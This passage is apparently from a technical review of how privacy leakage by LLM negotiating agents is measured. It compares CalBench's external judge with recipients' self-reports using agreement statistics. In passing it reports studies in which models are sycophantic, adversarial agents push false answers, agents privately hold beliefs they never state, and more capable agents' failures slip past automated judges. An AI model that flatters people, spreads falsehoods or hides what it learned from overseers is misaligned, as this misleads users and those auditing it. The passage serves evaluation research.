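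PrivacyLens uses a 7-billion-parameter model, and its kappa of about 0.51 on this question is close to the 0.491 that the 70B model reached on the harder inferability question. This suggests that the choice of model matters at least as much as the kind of disclosure. The comparison is rough, because kappa depends on how common leaks are in the sample. Ma and colleagues chose the 120 decisions partly by the judge's verdict, and their figures imply that the judge had found a leak in half of them. Over the whole run, it found one 18.9% of the time.

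The studies with high agreement also differed from the others in several ways. AgentCIScope and CI-Work used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. AgentCIScope's judge had an exact list of what to look for, and MuPPET's was told to ignore anything subtle. The inferability judge was a much weaker model and was asked a broader question, so we can't attribute its failure to the question alone.

A cleaner test would use one judge and one set of messages. People would mark each fact as stated, only inferable, or absent, and the researchers would report the judge's hits separately for the first two groups and its false alarms for the third. None of these five papers reports such a test. On the present evidence, the distinction between stated and inferable facts explains quite well which cases the better judges get wrong, but not why some judges do badly overall.

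### Making the inference instead of judging it

Ma and colleagues measured inferable disclosure without asking anyone what a reader could infer. They took a sensitive fact from a log and blanked out its most sensitive value. They then gave a model the filtered log and had it choose the missing value from four candidates of the same kind, such as four names or four sums of money. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a computer can mark the answers.

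They asked 1,237 of these questions about each version. Qwen3 32B still picked the right value 64.0% of the time when their strongest filter had removed it from the text. If the model either could identify the answer or guessed evenly among the four options, it could identify the answer in about (0.64 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 52% of cases. The human reader judged 35% of facts inferable after the same filter, but the model's task was easier because it chose from a shortlist.

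Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B took both tests. When asked whether a reader could infer a fact, they said yes for 15%, 86% and 37% of facts. When they had to make the inference themselves, their results were within a few points of each other in nearly every version of the test. The two tests used different items and formats, so the results aren't directly comparable, but these models seem to differ much more in their judgments of what readers can infer than in their own ability to infer it.

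CalBench's judge acts as the reader, so poor results from judges that estimate what a hypothetical reader would learn don't necessarily apply to it.

An inference test can also mislead, because a model can answer correctly without recovering anything private. In an earlier version, the model had to pick which of four facts belonged to a filtered log. It was right 93% to 98% of the time whichever filter the researchers had used, because it could recognize the case from the surrounding story. Similarly, a judge could answer "occupied" for every calendar slot and often be right, because calendars in this game are usually full.

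### Where people disagree

Some disagreement about leaks is about what is acceptable to share. Fu and colleagues had three office workers judge whether it was appropriate to send particular items to particular colleagues, and any two of them agreed in 81.0% to 88.5% of cases. In AgentCIScope, the contracts protected 157 facts, and the human annotator disputed that protection for about nine of them. For instance, the annotator thought it acceptable for hotel staff to learn some of a guest's preferences, since this could improve the service, and for a scholarship committee to see detailed academic records.

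An auditor who only wants to measure how much information a message gives away can avoid these disputes by asking the judge what the message reveals, not whether revealing it was allowed. People don't always agree on what a message reveals either. In CI-Work, two annotators disagreed in about 15% of cases on whether a message had used an item at all. The wording of the message seems to matter, since the five decisions the two readers disagreed on in the PrivacyLens recheck all involved filters that replaced or rephrased details.

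A paraphrase is harder to judge than a label such as "person 1", which plainly hides a name, because a paraphrase can keep part of a fact and readers have to decide whether that part is enough to count as revealing it. Much of what agents write in a negotiation is partly revealing in this way. For example, "Mornings are difficult for me" reveals something about slots 0 to 3, but two careful readers could disagree about how much.

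It therefore makes sense to report a judge's agreement with people next to people's agreement with each other, as both CI-Work and Ma and colleagues do. Human labels can also improve the judge. Ma and colleagues cite concurrent work in which language models judging privacy agreed only moderately with human annotators unless conditioned on those annotators' judgments.

### Errors that don't average out

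A judge's errors can change which agent looks more discreet if they depend on who wrote the message or how it was written. Judging more messages doesn't correct these errors, though it would reduce the effect of random ones.

The 27B inferability judge shows how this happens. The human reader considered every fact in the unfiltered logs inferable, so all 33 of the judge's false alarms were on filtered text. The judge was least accurate on the versions that protected people best. Agents can differ in the same way, since one may state things outright while its successor hints at them. Checking the judge on the first agent's messages would then give little evidence of its accuracy on the second's.

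Published checks rarely test whether a judge is equally accurate for all the systems being compared. Guo and colleagues checked 50 tasks, all from one setup (GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's own agent framework), while the benchmark compares 12 setups with leak rates from 32.5% to 94.4%. Ruzzetti and colleagues checked three models separately and found a kappa of 0.922 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.869 and 0.884 for two Qwen3 models. Raw agreement differed by about two percentage points, which is too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

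#### Misleading text

A judge's reading also depends on the text around a disclosure. One filter that Ma and colleagues tested replaces real details with plausible false ones, such as a different address. Llama 3.3 70B was 11.5 percentage points worse than Qwen3 32B at recovering the real values after this filter, although the two were about equal on the other versions. In 25 cases Llama rejected all four candidates, nearly always because none matched the details in the document. Llama, the larger model, was apparently more inclined to believe the text. A judge that reads negotiation messages this way would presumably accept a lie about a full calendar, and would have less reason to doubt a more fluent lie.

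#### Judges that resemble the agents

A judge may also score a model differently when the two are alike. For this reason, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose three judges from different model families than the assistants, citing the 2025 paper *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Other studies tested agents from the judge's own company. In CI-Work, GPT-5.2 wrote the test cases and judged the results, and four of the nine agents were OpenAI models. In AgentCIScope, GPT-5.4 also wrote the test cases and judged the results, and the human check covered only an OpenAI agent.

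Such a bias could go either way in a privacy audit. A judge might flag fewer leaks in messages phrased like its own, or it might find more because it is better at reading hints written the way it would write them. The researchers could test this by splitting their human-labeled samples by model family and comparing misses and false alarms, but none of these papers reports that comparison. It would matter for CalBench, where the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also plays in every mixed team.

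#### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is unanimous but still wrong 20% of the time. PrivacyBench used a majority vote of three judges, and in each of the seven cases where the vote disagreed with the human, at least two judges must have made the same mistake about a hint.

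Agreement between two automated measures can likewise give false confidence. Besides the 27B judge, Ma and colleagues used a simple count of whether a fact's main words survived the filter. Both measures indicated that the filters left most facts intact, but the human labels contradicted them. Qwen3 32B would have seemed to confirm the two measures, since it called even more facts inferable than the 27B judge did. Llama 3.3 70B would have revealed a problem, because its agreement with the 27B judge was close to chance (a kappa of 0.070), but without human labels nobody could have told which of the two judges to believe.

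Better judges and more careful labels can reduce all of these errors. Even with both, parties who share private context can convey things to each other that no outsider can read.

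## How far the two methods agree

CalBench ran an external judge on games whose players had already filled in self-reports, so both methods scored the same senders on the same messages. The judge's total for leaked information was about two and a half times the recipients' total, even though the judge made fewer belief updates. The methods also often disagreed about which slots the messages had revealed.

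### Results of the CalBench audit

Zou and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the messages from 180 games. Mixed teams of five language models, with Llama 4 Maverick as the fifth player, played 90 of them. The other 90 came from DSM-private, the scripted program whose agents rate proposed slots from 0 to 11. The judge was called 2,702 times, each time on the messages one recipient received in one round. The results below are for the language-model games.

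| | Judge | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero belief updates | 7,870 | 10,445 |
| Truth-directed updates | 4,639 (58.9%) | about 5,515 (52.8%) |
| Calibrated leakage, in slots | 4,490.33 | 1,752.17 |
| Calibrated leakage above the five-slot floor | 2,552.33 | 1,491.33 |

A sender revealed about ten slots' worth of information per game by the judge's count, or 2.5 for each of its four recipients. Zou and colleagues think the gap between the judge's and the players' totals suggests that the judge is more sensitive to what messages imply, especially when agents state their availability or name free slots.

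They also compared the share of truth-directed updates for 447 senders, counting each agent once per game. The judge had the higher share for 256 of them, the self-reports had it for 182, and 9 were ties. Where the judge was ahead, it led by 17.4 percentage points on average, and the published averages imply that the self-reports led by about 20 points where they were ahead. Over all 447 senders, the judge's average lead was only 1.6 points. Its six-point lead in the table must therefore come mostly from senders about whom one or both methods made a lot of updates. (The two percentages may not have the same chance level either.)

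### Agreement cell by cell

The two methods' overall totals, whether similar or different, don't show whether the methods agree about which facts leaked. To check this, Zou and colleagues added up each method's ratings for each cell over the whole game and compared the sums.

| | Judge: change | Judge: no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: change | 4,472 | 3,442 | 7,914 |
| Self-report: no change | 2,356 | 14,457 | 16,813 |
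| Total | 6,828 | 17,899 | 24,727 |

The count of 14,457 cells that neither method marked was calculated by subtraction from the published figures. Ninety games contain 28,800 cells, so about 4,000 are missing from the comparison, and Zou and colleagues don't explain why. The missing cells probably make little difference. If neither method found a change in any of them, the published kappa of 0.353 would rise to about 0.38.

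Recipients reported a change in 65% of the cells that the judge marked, and the judge marked 57% of the cells in which recipients reported one. If each method had scattered its marks at random, they would have coincided in about

$$\frac{6{,}828 \times 7{,}914}{24{,}727} \approx 2{,}185$$

cells. They coincided in 4,472, about twice as many. Kappa for the plain question of whether a belief changed comes to about 0.44.

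This comparison with chance favors both methods because it assumes that they could have marked any slot, but a message that offers slots 5 and 8 gives little reason to mark slot 13. If the messages touched on only half of the cells, and each method marked cells at random within that half, the methods would overlap in about 4,370 cells, almost as many as they actually did. The half is only an illustration, because nobody has published how many cells the messages touched on. Still, the overlap may show little more than that both methods identified which slots were under discussion.

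The judge and the recipients agreed moderately well on where a message had revealed something, but rather poorly on what it had revealed. In the cells that both marked, they chose the same direction (toward "occupied" or toward "free") 64.3% of the time. The published kappa of 0.353 also counts "no change" as a possible answer. It implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement on direction, which gives a kappa of about 0.26 for direction alone.

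The correlation between the two methods' ratings was 0.290 over all cells and 0.426 over the cells that both had marked. In the cells both had marked, the methods agreed on direction 64.3% of the time, which would produce a correlation lower than 0.426 if every rating had the same size. This suggests that they agreed more often on strong updates than on weak ones. Zou and colleagues call the overall agreement weak to moderate.

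#### Shared mistakes

Some of this agreement seems to come from both methods making the same mistake. The judge was right about direction 58.9% of the time and the recipients 52.8%. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed in about 50.5% of cases (0.589 × 0.528 + 0.411 × 0.472), but they agreed in 64.3%.

They could have been more accurate in the cells that both marked, but that doesn't explain it very well. To agree 64.3% of the time with independent errors, both would have to be right in about 77% of those cells. Their overall success rates would then leave them right in only about a quarter of the cells that just one of them marked, which is far worse than tossing a coin. (This assumes that the success rates, which are published by update, are about the same by cell.)

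The judge and the recipient seem most likely to make the same mistake when an agent offers to use a slot that holds a movable errand. Both may infer that the slot is empty, in which case both answers are marked wrong when checked against the calendar.

#### Cells that only one method marked

Each of the 2,356 judge-only cells usually means that the recipient didn't make the inference, didn't report it, or was right not to make it. Earlier knowledge is a less common explanation because the comparison adds up reports from the whole game. If the judge marks a fact that the recipient already knew from an earlier round, the recipient's report from that round still counts. In a few cases, a recipient's reports may have moved one way in one round and back in a later one, for a sum of zero.

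The 3,442 cells that only recipients marked could reflect information the judge missed for lack of context, or they could be guesses. Checking the recipients' reports in these cells against the calendars could help to separate the two. If the reports were right more often than uninformed reports would be, the judge missed real information. Otherwise, the extra cells are mostly noise. The audit's saved tables should contain the data for this check, but the published results don't include it.

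### Where the gap in the totals comes from

Calibrated leakage is the number of truth-directed updates multiplied by their average size. The judge made 4,639 of these updates, averaging about 0.97 of a slot each, while the recipients made 5,515, averaging about 0.32. (These averages come from dividing the published totals, and Zou and colleagues don't report them.) Since the judge made fewer truth-directed updates, the 2.6-fold gap is due entirely to the larger average size of its updates.

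The judge's nonzero ratings in these games averaged 2.92 out of 3 in magnitude, so at least 92% of them must have been +3 or −3. Its ratings were just as extreme when they were wrong, averaging 0.98 of a slot for updates that pointed away from the truth. A rating of 3 ought to mean near certainty, but about two in five of this judge's ratings pointed the wrong way. Its totals are therefore poor measures of how much a reader should learn, even if it often identifies the right slots. The judge could use the middle of the scale when there was reason to, since its ratings of DSM-private's messages averaged 2.18.

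Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) also found frequent small changes, like the ones CalBench's recipients reported (*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*). They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated each person. The models changed their stance more often than the people did, but in smaller steps. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model may tend to take an action because the prompt mentions it, though they didn't test this.

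That tendency would fit recipients that have to fill in 64 ratings after every round, but the judge, also a language model, did the opposite. The difference may be due to the questions. CalBench asks a recipient how its own belief changed, but asks the judge what the recipient *should* come to believe. A statement like "slot 4 is taken" seems to warrant a +3 on the judge's question, regardless of how it affected the recipient.

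#### Half-slots again

Some of the gap probably comes from the units of the published self-report total rather than from how the methods used the scale. The smallest nonzero rating counts as a third of a slot, so an average of 0.32 again suggests that this total is in half-slots. The audit provides two more reasons to think so.

The self-report total before the floor is subtracted is given as 1,752.17, but it may really be twice that, 3,504.33 whole slots, which would explain two oddities. First, a sum of thirds has to end in .00, .33 or .67. The judge's totals all do, but 1,752.17 ends in a sixth, as a sum of half-size thirds can. Second, subtracting the same floor from two totals should normally widen the ratio between them, but here the ratio of the judge's total to the self-report total shrinks from 2.6 (4,490 to 1,752) to 1.7 (2,552 to 1,491).

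| Judge divided by self-reports | As published | With self-reports converted from half-slots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of truth-directed updates | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average size of a truth-directed update | 3.05 | 1.52 |
| Calibrated leakage | 2.56 | 1.28 |

On this reading, the judge found only 28% more leakage than the recipients reported. The judge still gave each update about 50% more weight than the recipients did, so they do use the scale differently, but half of the published gap would come from a mistake in the units.

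Token probabilities could also explain an average below a third, but they probably didn't enter the published scores. These are the probabilities a model assigned to the possible digits of its answer. The scoring software collects them "when available", and a 1 that the model gave with 90% probability might then count as only 0.9 of a third. A total built from such fractions could end in any two decimals, but both published self-report totals (1,752.17 and 1,491.33) end in exact sixths. The chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 280.

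#### The floor

The floor removes 1,938 slots from the judge's total but only 261 from the self-reports as published. If 261 were right, at most 52 of the 450 senders could have reached five slots, and nearly all the others would have revealed almost nothing. That is hard to believe of agents that scheduled most of their meetings. With the self-reports in whole slots, the floor removes 2,013, which is close to the judge's figure.

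Converting from half-slots doesn't resolve every discrepancy. The 1,491.33 slots left above the floor average 3.3 per sender per game, which is below even the lowest model's average in the games with varied costs (3.49). The games with uniform costs would have to average still less to make up the difference. In the first-speaker analysis, a sender's leakage above the floor is 4.71 slots in a meeting where it spoke first and 3.78 in other meetings. An agent takes part in three meetings on average, so that would be about 12 slots per game, but the whole-game average before subtracting the floor is only 3.9, or 7.8 after converting from half-slots. The figures for meetings and for games must come from different calculations. Comparing amounts would require recomputing both methods' scores from the individual ratings.

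#### Fewer wrong updates

Calibrated leakage doesn't count wrong updates, so it doesn't show what may be the judge's main advantage, that it made fewer of them. The judge made 3,231 wrong updates and the recipients made about 4,930. Subtracting wrong updates from right ones leaves 1,408 for the judge and 585 for the recipients. The subtraction is fair only if chance would have produced as many right updates as wrong ones, which isn't certain here. Still, the judge may well have extracted more real information from the messages than the recipients reported. Its lower number of wrong updates is better evidence of this than its leakage total.

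### The reversed result for DSM-private

The judge's calibrated total for DSM-private was 327.67 slots, compared with 863.64 from the fixed rules that CalBench applies to typed messages. The judge's raw total, which counts movement in either direction, was 1,344.67, higher than the rules' total.

Most of the reversal comes from asking the judge about occupancy when the program's messages are about feasibility. At a density of 0.8, a quarter of the slots start out empty. A judge that assumed every feasible slot was empty would be right about a quarter of the time at that density, and 24% of the judge's belief movement was truth-directed. The rule-based score has no truth check, so it doesn't discard anything it counts.

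The raw comparison is also misleading because the rule-based score counts half-slots, while the judge's counts whole slots. The rule-based score is equivalent to about 1,727 whole slots, so the judge's score was lower even before the truth check.

These games could provide a better test of the judge because their rules specify what each typed message implies about feasibility, a reference the English messages lack. An auditor could rerun the judge on the typed messages, ask it whether the sender can use each slot, and check its answers against the rules. The rules leave out some inferences, but a judge that couldn't get the clear cases right would be hard to trust on English messages.

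### Self-reports as a lower bound

Zou and colleagues describe self-reported leakage as a lower bound on what the messages reveal. This is reasonable because a recipient can overlook an implication or fail to report it. The judge's higher total also seems to confirm the lower bound.

An earlier version of CalBench made a similar claim for a score based on search patterns. The claim was easier to defend there because patterns miss unusual phrasings but rarely match things they shouldn't. When the team checked a later set of patterns by hand, all 15 messages that matched the pattern for offering one's own slot did contain such an offer, but the pattern found only about 65% of the offers in the sample. A count with errors like these is likely to be too low.

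Self-reports are not a lower bound in the same way, because recipients added things as well as leaving them out. Of their nonzero reports, 47% pointed away from the truth. Whatever produced those reports probably also produced some that happened to point the right way, and the score counts these as leakage. Recipients also returned 10,445 nonzero ratings for 7,914 cells, so the score counts some cells more than once. The judge found nothing in 43% of the cells that recipients marked. Some of these may be good inferences from context that the judge lacked, but there should be few such cells if recipients were only leaving things out.

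The existing logs may allow a direct test of how much recipients report beyond what they read in messages. The judge was called 2,702 times, close to the 2,700 expected if only the three participants in each meeting had received messages (180 games × 5 rounds × 3). The agents sitting out a meeting therefore seem to have received almost none, yet CalBench asked them for self-reports too. About 900 of the 2,250 forms in the language-model games would then come from agents with nothing new to read. Any changes reported on those forms would show how much agents claim to have learned without receiving messages. Someone would first have to check that these agents had no other news about the round, such as where the meeting ended up.

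Until someone runs that test, the self-report score is an estimate that could be too high or too low. The judge's higher total can't resolve this, because it depends heavily on the judge's tendency to answer 3.

### What else differs between the judge and the recipients

The audit doesn't isolate the effect of asking an outsider. For four of the five players, the judge is also a different model. The judge sees only one round of messages, while the recipient can look back over the whole game. The judge also has to estimate how much a belief should change without being told what the recipient believed beforehand. Pohl and colleagues found that having the starting view can matter a great deal. Five of their six models showed no significant overall bias in predicting a person's final view when given the person's real starting view, but all six were biased when they had to guess it from a description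 of the person.

The audit includes no hand labels of what the messages reveal about each slot, so disagreements between the methods can only be checked against the calendar, which shows what was true but not what a message implied. Zou and colleagues used only one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also played in every language-model game. They could compare how well the judge agrees with Gemini 3.1 Pro's self-reports and with the other players' self-reports. If it agrees much better with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, then part of the disagreement is due to differences between models rather than between methods.

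They also don't report running either method twice. Two noisy measurements can't agree perfectly even if they measure the same thing. If each method's ratings correlated at 0.7 with those from a repeat run, for example, the observed correlation of 0.426 would correspond to about 0.61 with the noise removed. Without repeat runs, it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to noise.

### The same model inside and outside the conversation

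Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, kept the model and the text the same and changed only the point of view. They used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded by a reply marks it with a delta symbol. The researchers took 3,016 matched pairs of replies from 2,262 posts. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had earned a delta.

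Eight models judged each reply separately under two prompts. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and reported whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person version, it acted as an outside observer and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The wording was otherwise nearly identical.

The first-person answers hardly matched the posters' own verdicts. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Unstable answers weren't the main reason, since seven of the eight models gave much the same answers in three separate runs, with kappas between 0.739 and 0.900. The posters' verdicts are somewhat noisy, because a poster may be persuaded only after further discussion, and a delta covers anything from a partial concession to a complete change of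 mind.

All eight models reported less change as observers than as posters. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose published error rates imply that it reported a change of view for about 80% of replies as the poster and about 20% as the observer. Its overall error rate was similar in both roles, at 45.6% as the poster and 46.8% as the observer, because the observer role mostly replaced false alarms with misses. Chen and colleagues link the gap between roles to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is addressing them. The argument is addressed directly to a model in the poster's role, which makes the model more likely to agree.

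These results help to put CalBench's kappa of 0.353 in perspective.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Point of view | Model and text | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| Model | First-person point of view and text | 0.190 to 0.548 |
| Point of view, context, question and usually model (CalBench) | The round's messages | 0.353 |

The tasks and answer scales differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But changing either the role or the model can produce more disagreement than CalBench found. The kappa in CalBench therefore doesn't show that recipients have information about their own beliefs that the judge lacks.

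#### Why the direction seems to differ

The external judge reported less change than the agents did in the persuasion study, but more total change than they did in CalBench. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. The persuasion study recorded only whether a view had changed, not by how much. By that measure, CalBench's judge also reported less change, with 7,870 updates against the recipients' 10,445. Its total was higher only because its updates were larger on average.

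This similarity may be partly accidental, because CalBench's recipients also filled in forms for rounds in which they probably received no messages, and the judge didn't. The outsiders' tasks also differed, since the observer in the persuasion study had to predict what one particular, possibly stubborn person concluded, while CalBench's judge had to say what a recipient should conclude. A reader may think an argument should persuade someone and still doubt that it will.

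CalBench also puts less pressure on agents to concede. A recipient that reads "slot 4 is taken" isn't defending an opinion, and it answers the researchers privately rather than replying to the sender. More importantly, each model in the persuasion study played a person whose real views it had read in a post, so it wasn't reporting its own beliefs. The study shows how much the choice of role can change a model's answers about the same text, but not whether an agent reports its own belief changes accurately.

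### Beliefs that don't appear in the messages

An external judge also detected less in *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), where the comparison was with the agents' own answers. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the ten were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents the question. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, separately labeled each agent's public message as endorsing the false claim, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it.

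With three adversaries, the other agents gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of the turns that followed an adversary's message, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. One agent, Grace, privately gave the wrong birthplace for Jan van de Cappelle both before and after the second round, but in the chat she only asked why so many of the others remembered a different city. In 57.8% of all turns with a false private answer, the public message hedged or ignored the claim.

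The public figure may be somewhat low, since Huang and colleagues point out that implicit endorsements are easy to miss. A second judge confirmed most of the labels for private answers (kappa 0.82), but they report no such check for the public ones. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because 87.7% of the false private answers existed before the round began.

This judge labeled what an agent said in the messages it sent, while CalBench's judge rates what an agent should infer from the messages it received, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that an auditor shouldn't look for agent 0's knowledge of slot 4 in its later messages, because agent 0 may have that information and never mention it.

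Huang and colleagues tested whether the private answers merely summarized the discussion, which would mean they added little to the transcript. Using the saved conversations that included three adversaries, they asked the same agents separately for their own view and for the group's conclusion. When asked for their own view, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. In 13.7% of cases, an agent said that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own. So the agents could at least sometimes distinguish their own answer from what the discussion seemed to have concluded. CalBench could include a similar test by asking agent 0 both what it now believes about slot 4 and what the messages imply about it.

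The models also differed in how often they switched to false answers. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered correctly on 85% of the facts before the discussion. After a discussion with three adversaries, HY3 gave the false answer on 25% of those facts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%. Each model's agents talked only to agents running the same model, so the two groups didn't read identical messages, but the adversaries had the same instructions in both. A judge that isn't told which model received the messages has no good way to predict this difference.

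## Whether the judge should check the self-report or replace it

Zou and colleagues keep self-reports as their main privacy measure for language-model agents and use the external judge as a robustness check, a second measurement that tests whether a result holds under a different method. They justify this by the moderate but incomplete agreement between the two. But agreement is symmetric, so a kappa of 0.353 would equally support using self-reports to check the judge. Choosing the main measure requires a reason other than agreement.

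### The argument for a robustness check

The argument needs four premises.

1. The audit should measure what recipients came to believe.
2. Recipients' self-reports measure this.
3. The judge measures a different quantity, which is what an outsider could infer from the messages.
4. The two methods agree enough to support each other but too little to be interchangeable.

The focus on beliefs fits the definition of VPS, but a user can lose privacy before anyone draws the inference. If agent 0 misses what the babysitter message implies about slot 4, the message stays in its thread, where a more capable model could read it next month. Zou and colleagues seem to accept part of this, because they also call the self-report score a lower bound on the leakage observable in the chat. That description makes sense only if the score is meant to measure what the chat contains. A defender of self-reports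 can reply that CalBench compares agents by what they gave away to four particular teammates in one game, and that an agent shouldn't get a worse score for an implication none of them noticed. This seems right for a simulation whose messages nobody will reuse, but it is much less convincing for an assistant whose messages stay on another company's servers.

Whether self-reports measure beliefs is an empirical question, and the evidence is better for capable models than for weak ones. Zou and colleagues take the incomplete overlap between self-reports and the judge as support for the view that self-reports are more than a noisy stand-in for outside annotation. But a noisy stand-in would also overlap incompletely, so an auditor would still have to test the reports against the recipients' later moves. Even if agent 0 answers only by rereading its thread, its reading should still be closer to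 its belief than a stranger's would be, because it has its own calendar and message history and uses the same weights that will choose its next move.

The judge gives one model's opinion of what an outsider should infer. It nearly always answers +3 or −3, even though many of those answers have the wrong sign. A judge that isn't very accurate can still be a useful check if its mistakes differ from those in the self-reports. In CalBench, however, the two methods may share mistakes, because both rely on language models reading the same words and Gemini 3.1 Pro is used for both.

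The claim that the methods agree "enough" is the hardest to defend, because Zou and colleagues name no level of agreement that would have counted as a failure. They could have described a kappa of 0.8 as validation and one of 0.1 as a sign that the methods complement each other. A better defense would be to check whether the judge reproduces CalBench's ranking of agents, a result it could overturn. In games with uniform costs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked 13.68 slots above the floor on average and GPT-5.4 Mini leaked 5.38. If the judge put the agents in the same order, the ranking would be less likely to come from the recipients' rating habits. The published audit compares totals, directions and cells, but not the ranking. The saved tables include scores for each sender, so the ranking should be quick to check.

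### The case for replacement

An auditor who cares about privacy risk should measure what a reader could infer from the messages, rather than what a particular reader did infer, because the user can't control who will eventually read them or how carefully.

Using the judge also avoids holding the sender responsible for the recipients' skill and rating habits, which the sender can't control. A self-report score depends partly on these, while a judge gives identical messages the same score, apart from random variation.

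A judge also has practical advantages. It needs no cooperation from the agents, which matters when the recipient belongs to another company or has a reason to hide what it learned. It also works on stored transcripts. CalBench saved the cases it gave to the judge, so anyone with the files could give them to a different judge or ask the same judge a better question. Collecting new self-reports would require each recipient's full thread and access to the same model, both of which a company may refuse to provide.

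Finally, a judge applies one scale to all senders, but its error rates can still differ between them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this on software patches from 35 coding agents. Three judges decided whether each patch fixed the reported problem, and the projects' own tests supplied the reference answers. Li compared 20 pairs of agent versions under each judge. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, a difference in the judge's error rates between the two versions detectably biased the result. The judges also accepted more of the failed patches when a more capable agent had written them. A more capable negotiator could likewise leak in ways that are harder to spot, and so look more discreet than it is.

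The bias can also come from something irrelevant. In another of Li's datasets, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalized a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark's own scores.

#### Drift and missing context

A judge can change over time, so the usual precaution is to rescore a fixed set of labeled outputs now and then. This will detect a change in the judge, but as Li points out, it can't detect errors that arise because a new agent writes differently, since the new agent's outputs aren't in the set. A judge can also become unavailable. Li had four judges for the coding agents but left one out of the main analysis because a provider stopped returning its verdicts.

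A judge that reads one round of messages will miss anything that depends on earlier rounds or on the recipient's calendar. Showing the judge that context could help, but it can also change the ratings for the wrong reasons. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had an agent answer a question, read the views of six named people and answer again. Six judges then rated the same final answer twice, once with those views visible and once without. Seeing the views changed the ratings, making the six people's influence on the agent look larger with some judges and smaller with others.

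An auditor who gives the judge the recipient's whole history should therefore also run the judge on the round's messages alone. If the judge marks slot 4 only when it has the history, the auditor can look for an earlier message that explains the mark. If there is none, the extra context has probably biased the judge's answer.

Despite these drawbacks, the judge is still meant to measure the right quantity for someone who cares about risk. But agreement with self-reports can't show how well the judge measures it.

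### Why agreement cannot pick the better method

Sorting cells by two yes-or-no answers gives four counts with a known total, so the table contains three independent numbers. Describing the methods' accuracy takes five numbers: each method's sensitivity (the share of real leaks it flags), each method's specificity (the share of other cells it doesn't flag), and the true share of leaks. Many combinations of these five fit the same table.

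In the earlier made-up example of 100 cells, self-reports mark 50, the judge marks 40, and they overlap on 30. Kappa is 0.4 whether the self-reports are exactly right and the judge finds only 60% of the leaks, or the judge is exactly right and 20 of the recipients' 50 marks are false alarms.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they have two tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who has it. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that applying both tests in two populations with different rates of disease can solve it. The results give six independent numbers, which are enough to estimate the six unknowns (two disease rates and two error rates for each test) if each test's error rates are the same in both populations. The method also assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the truth. In a privacy audit, this would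 mean that when a message does reveal something, a miss by the judge doesn't make a miss by the recipient any more likely, and the same holds for false alarms when it doesn't.

This assumption often fails in medicine because tests work in similar ways, or because all of them are worse at detecting mild cases, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. Both reasons apply here, since the judge and the recipient are language models with similar training, and both are worse at detecting faint hints than plain statements.

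#### How shared errors pass for validity

Suppose that the judge and the recipients each say, for each of 100 slots, whether it is occupied, and that each gets 70 right. In 20 cases, the sender offers a slot that it would first have to clear, and both wrongly conclude that the slot is empty. Each also makes 10 mistakes that the other does not.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report right | 60 | 10 |
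| Self-report wrong | 10 | 20 |

An auditor without the calendars sees only that the methods agree on 80 slots. If the auditor assumes that both have the same accuracy $a$, whatever the slot holds, and that their errors are independent, the agreement rate should be

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.80,$$

which gives an accuracy of about 89%. The real figure is 70%. Two methods that were 70% accurate and really did make independent errors would agree on only 58 slots.

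Adding a third opinion can make this worse. Suppose a human reader gets 85 of the slots right and makes mistakes unrelated to the models' mistakes. The reader then agrees with each model on about 64 slots. Under the same assumptions, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit agreement rates of 80%, 64% and 64% are about 89% for each model and 68% for the human. The human is the most accurate of the three but gets the lowest estimate because the two models share mistakes.

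Shared errors on this scale are realistic for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent judges is

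$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The correlation was 0.56, so the three gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Choosing a second judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07, so a weaker judge can sometimes give a more informative second opinion, even though it makes more mistakes. These judges were comparing responses, not inferring facts about calendars, so the correlations may differ in a privacy audit.

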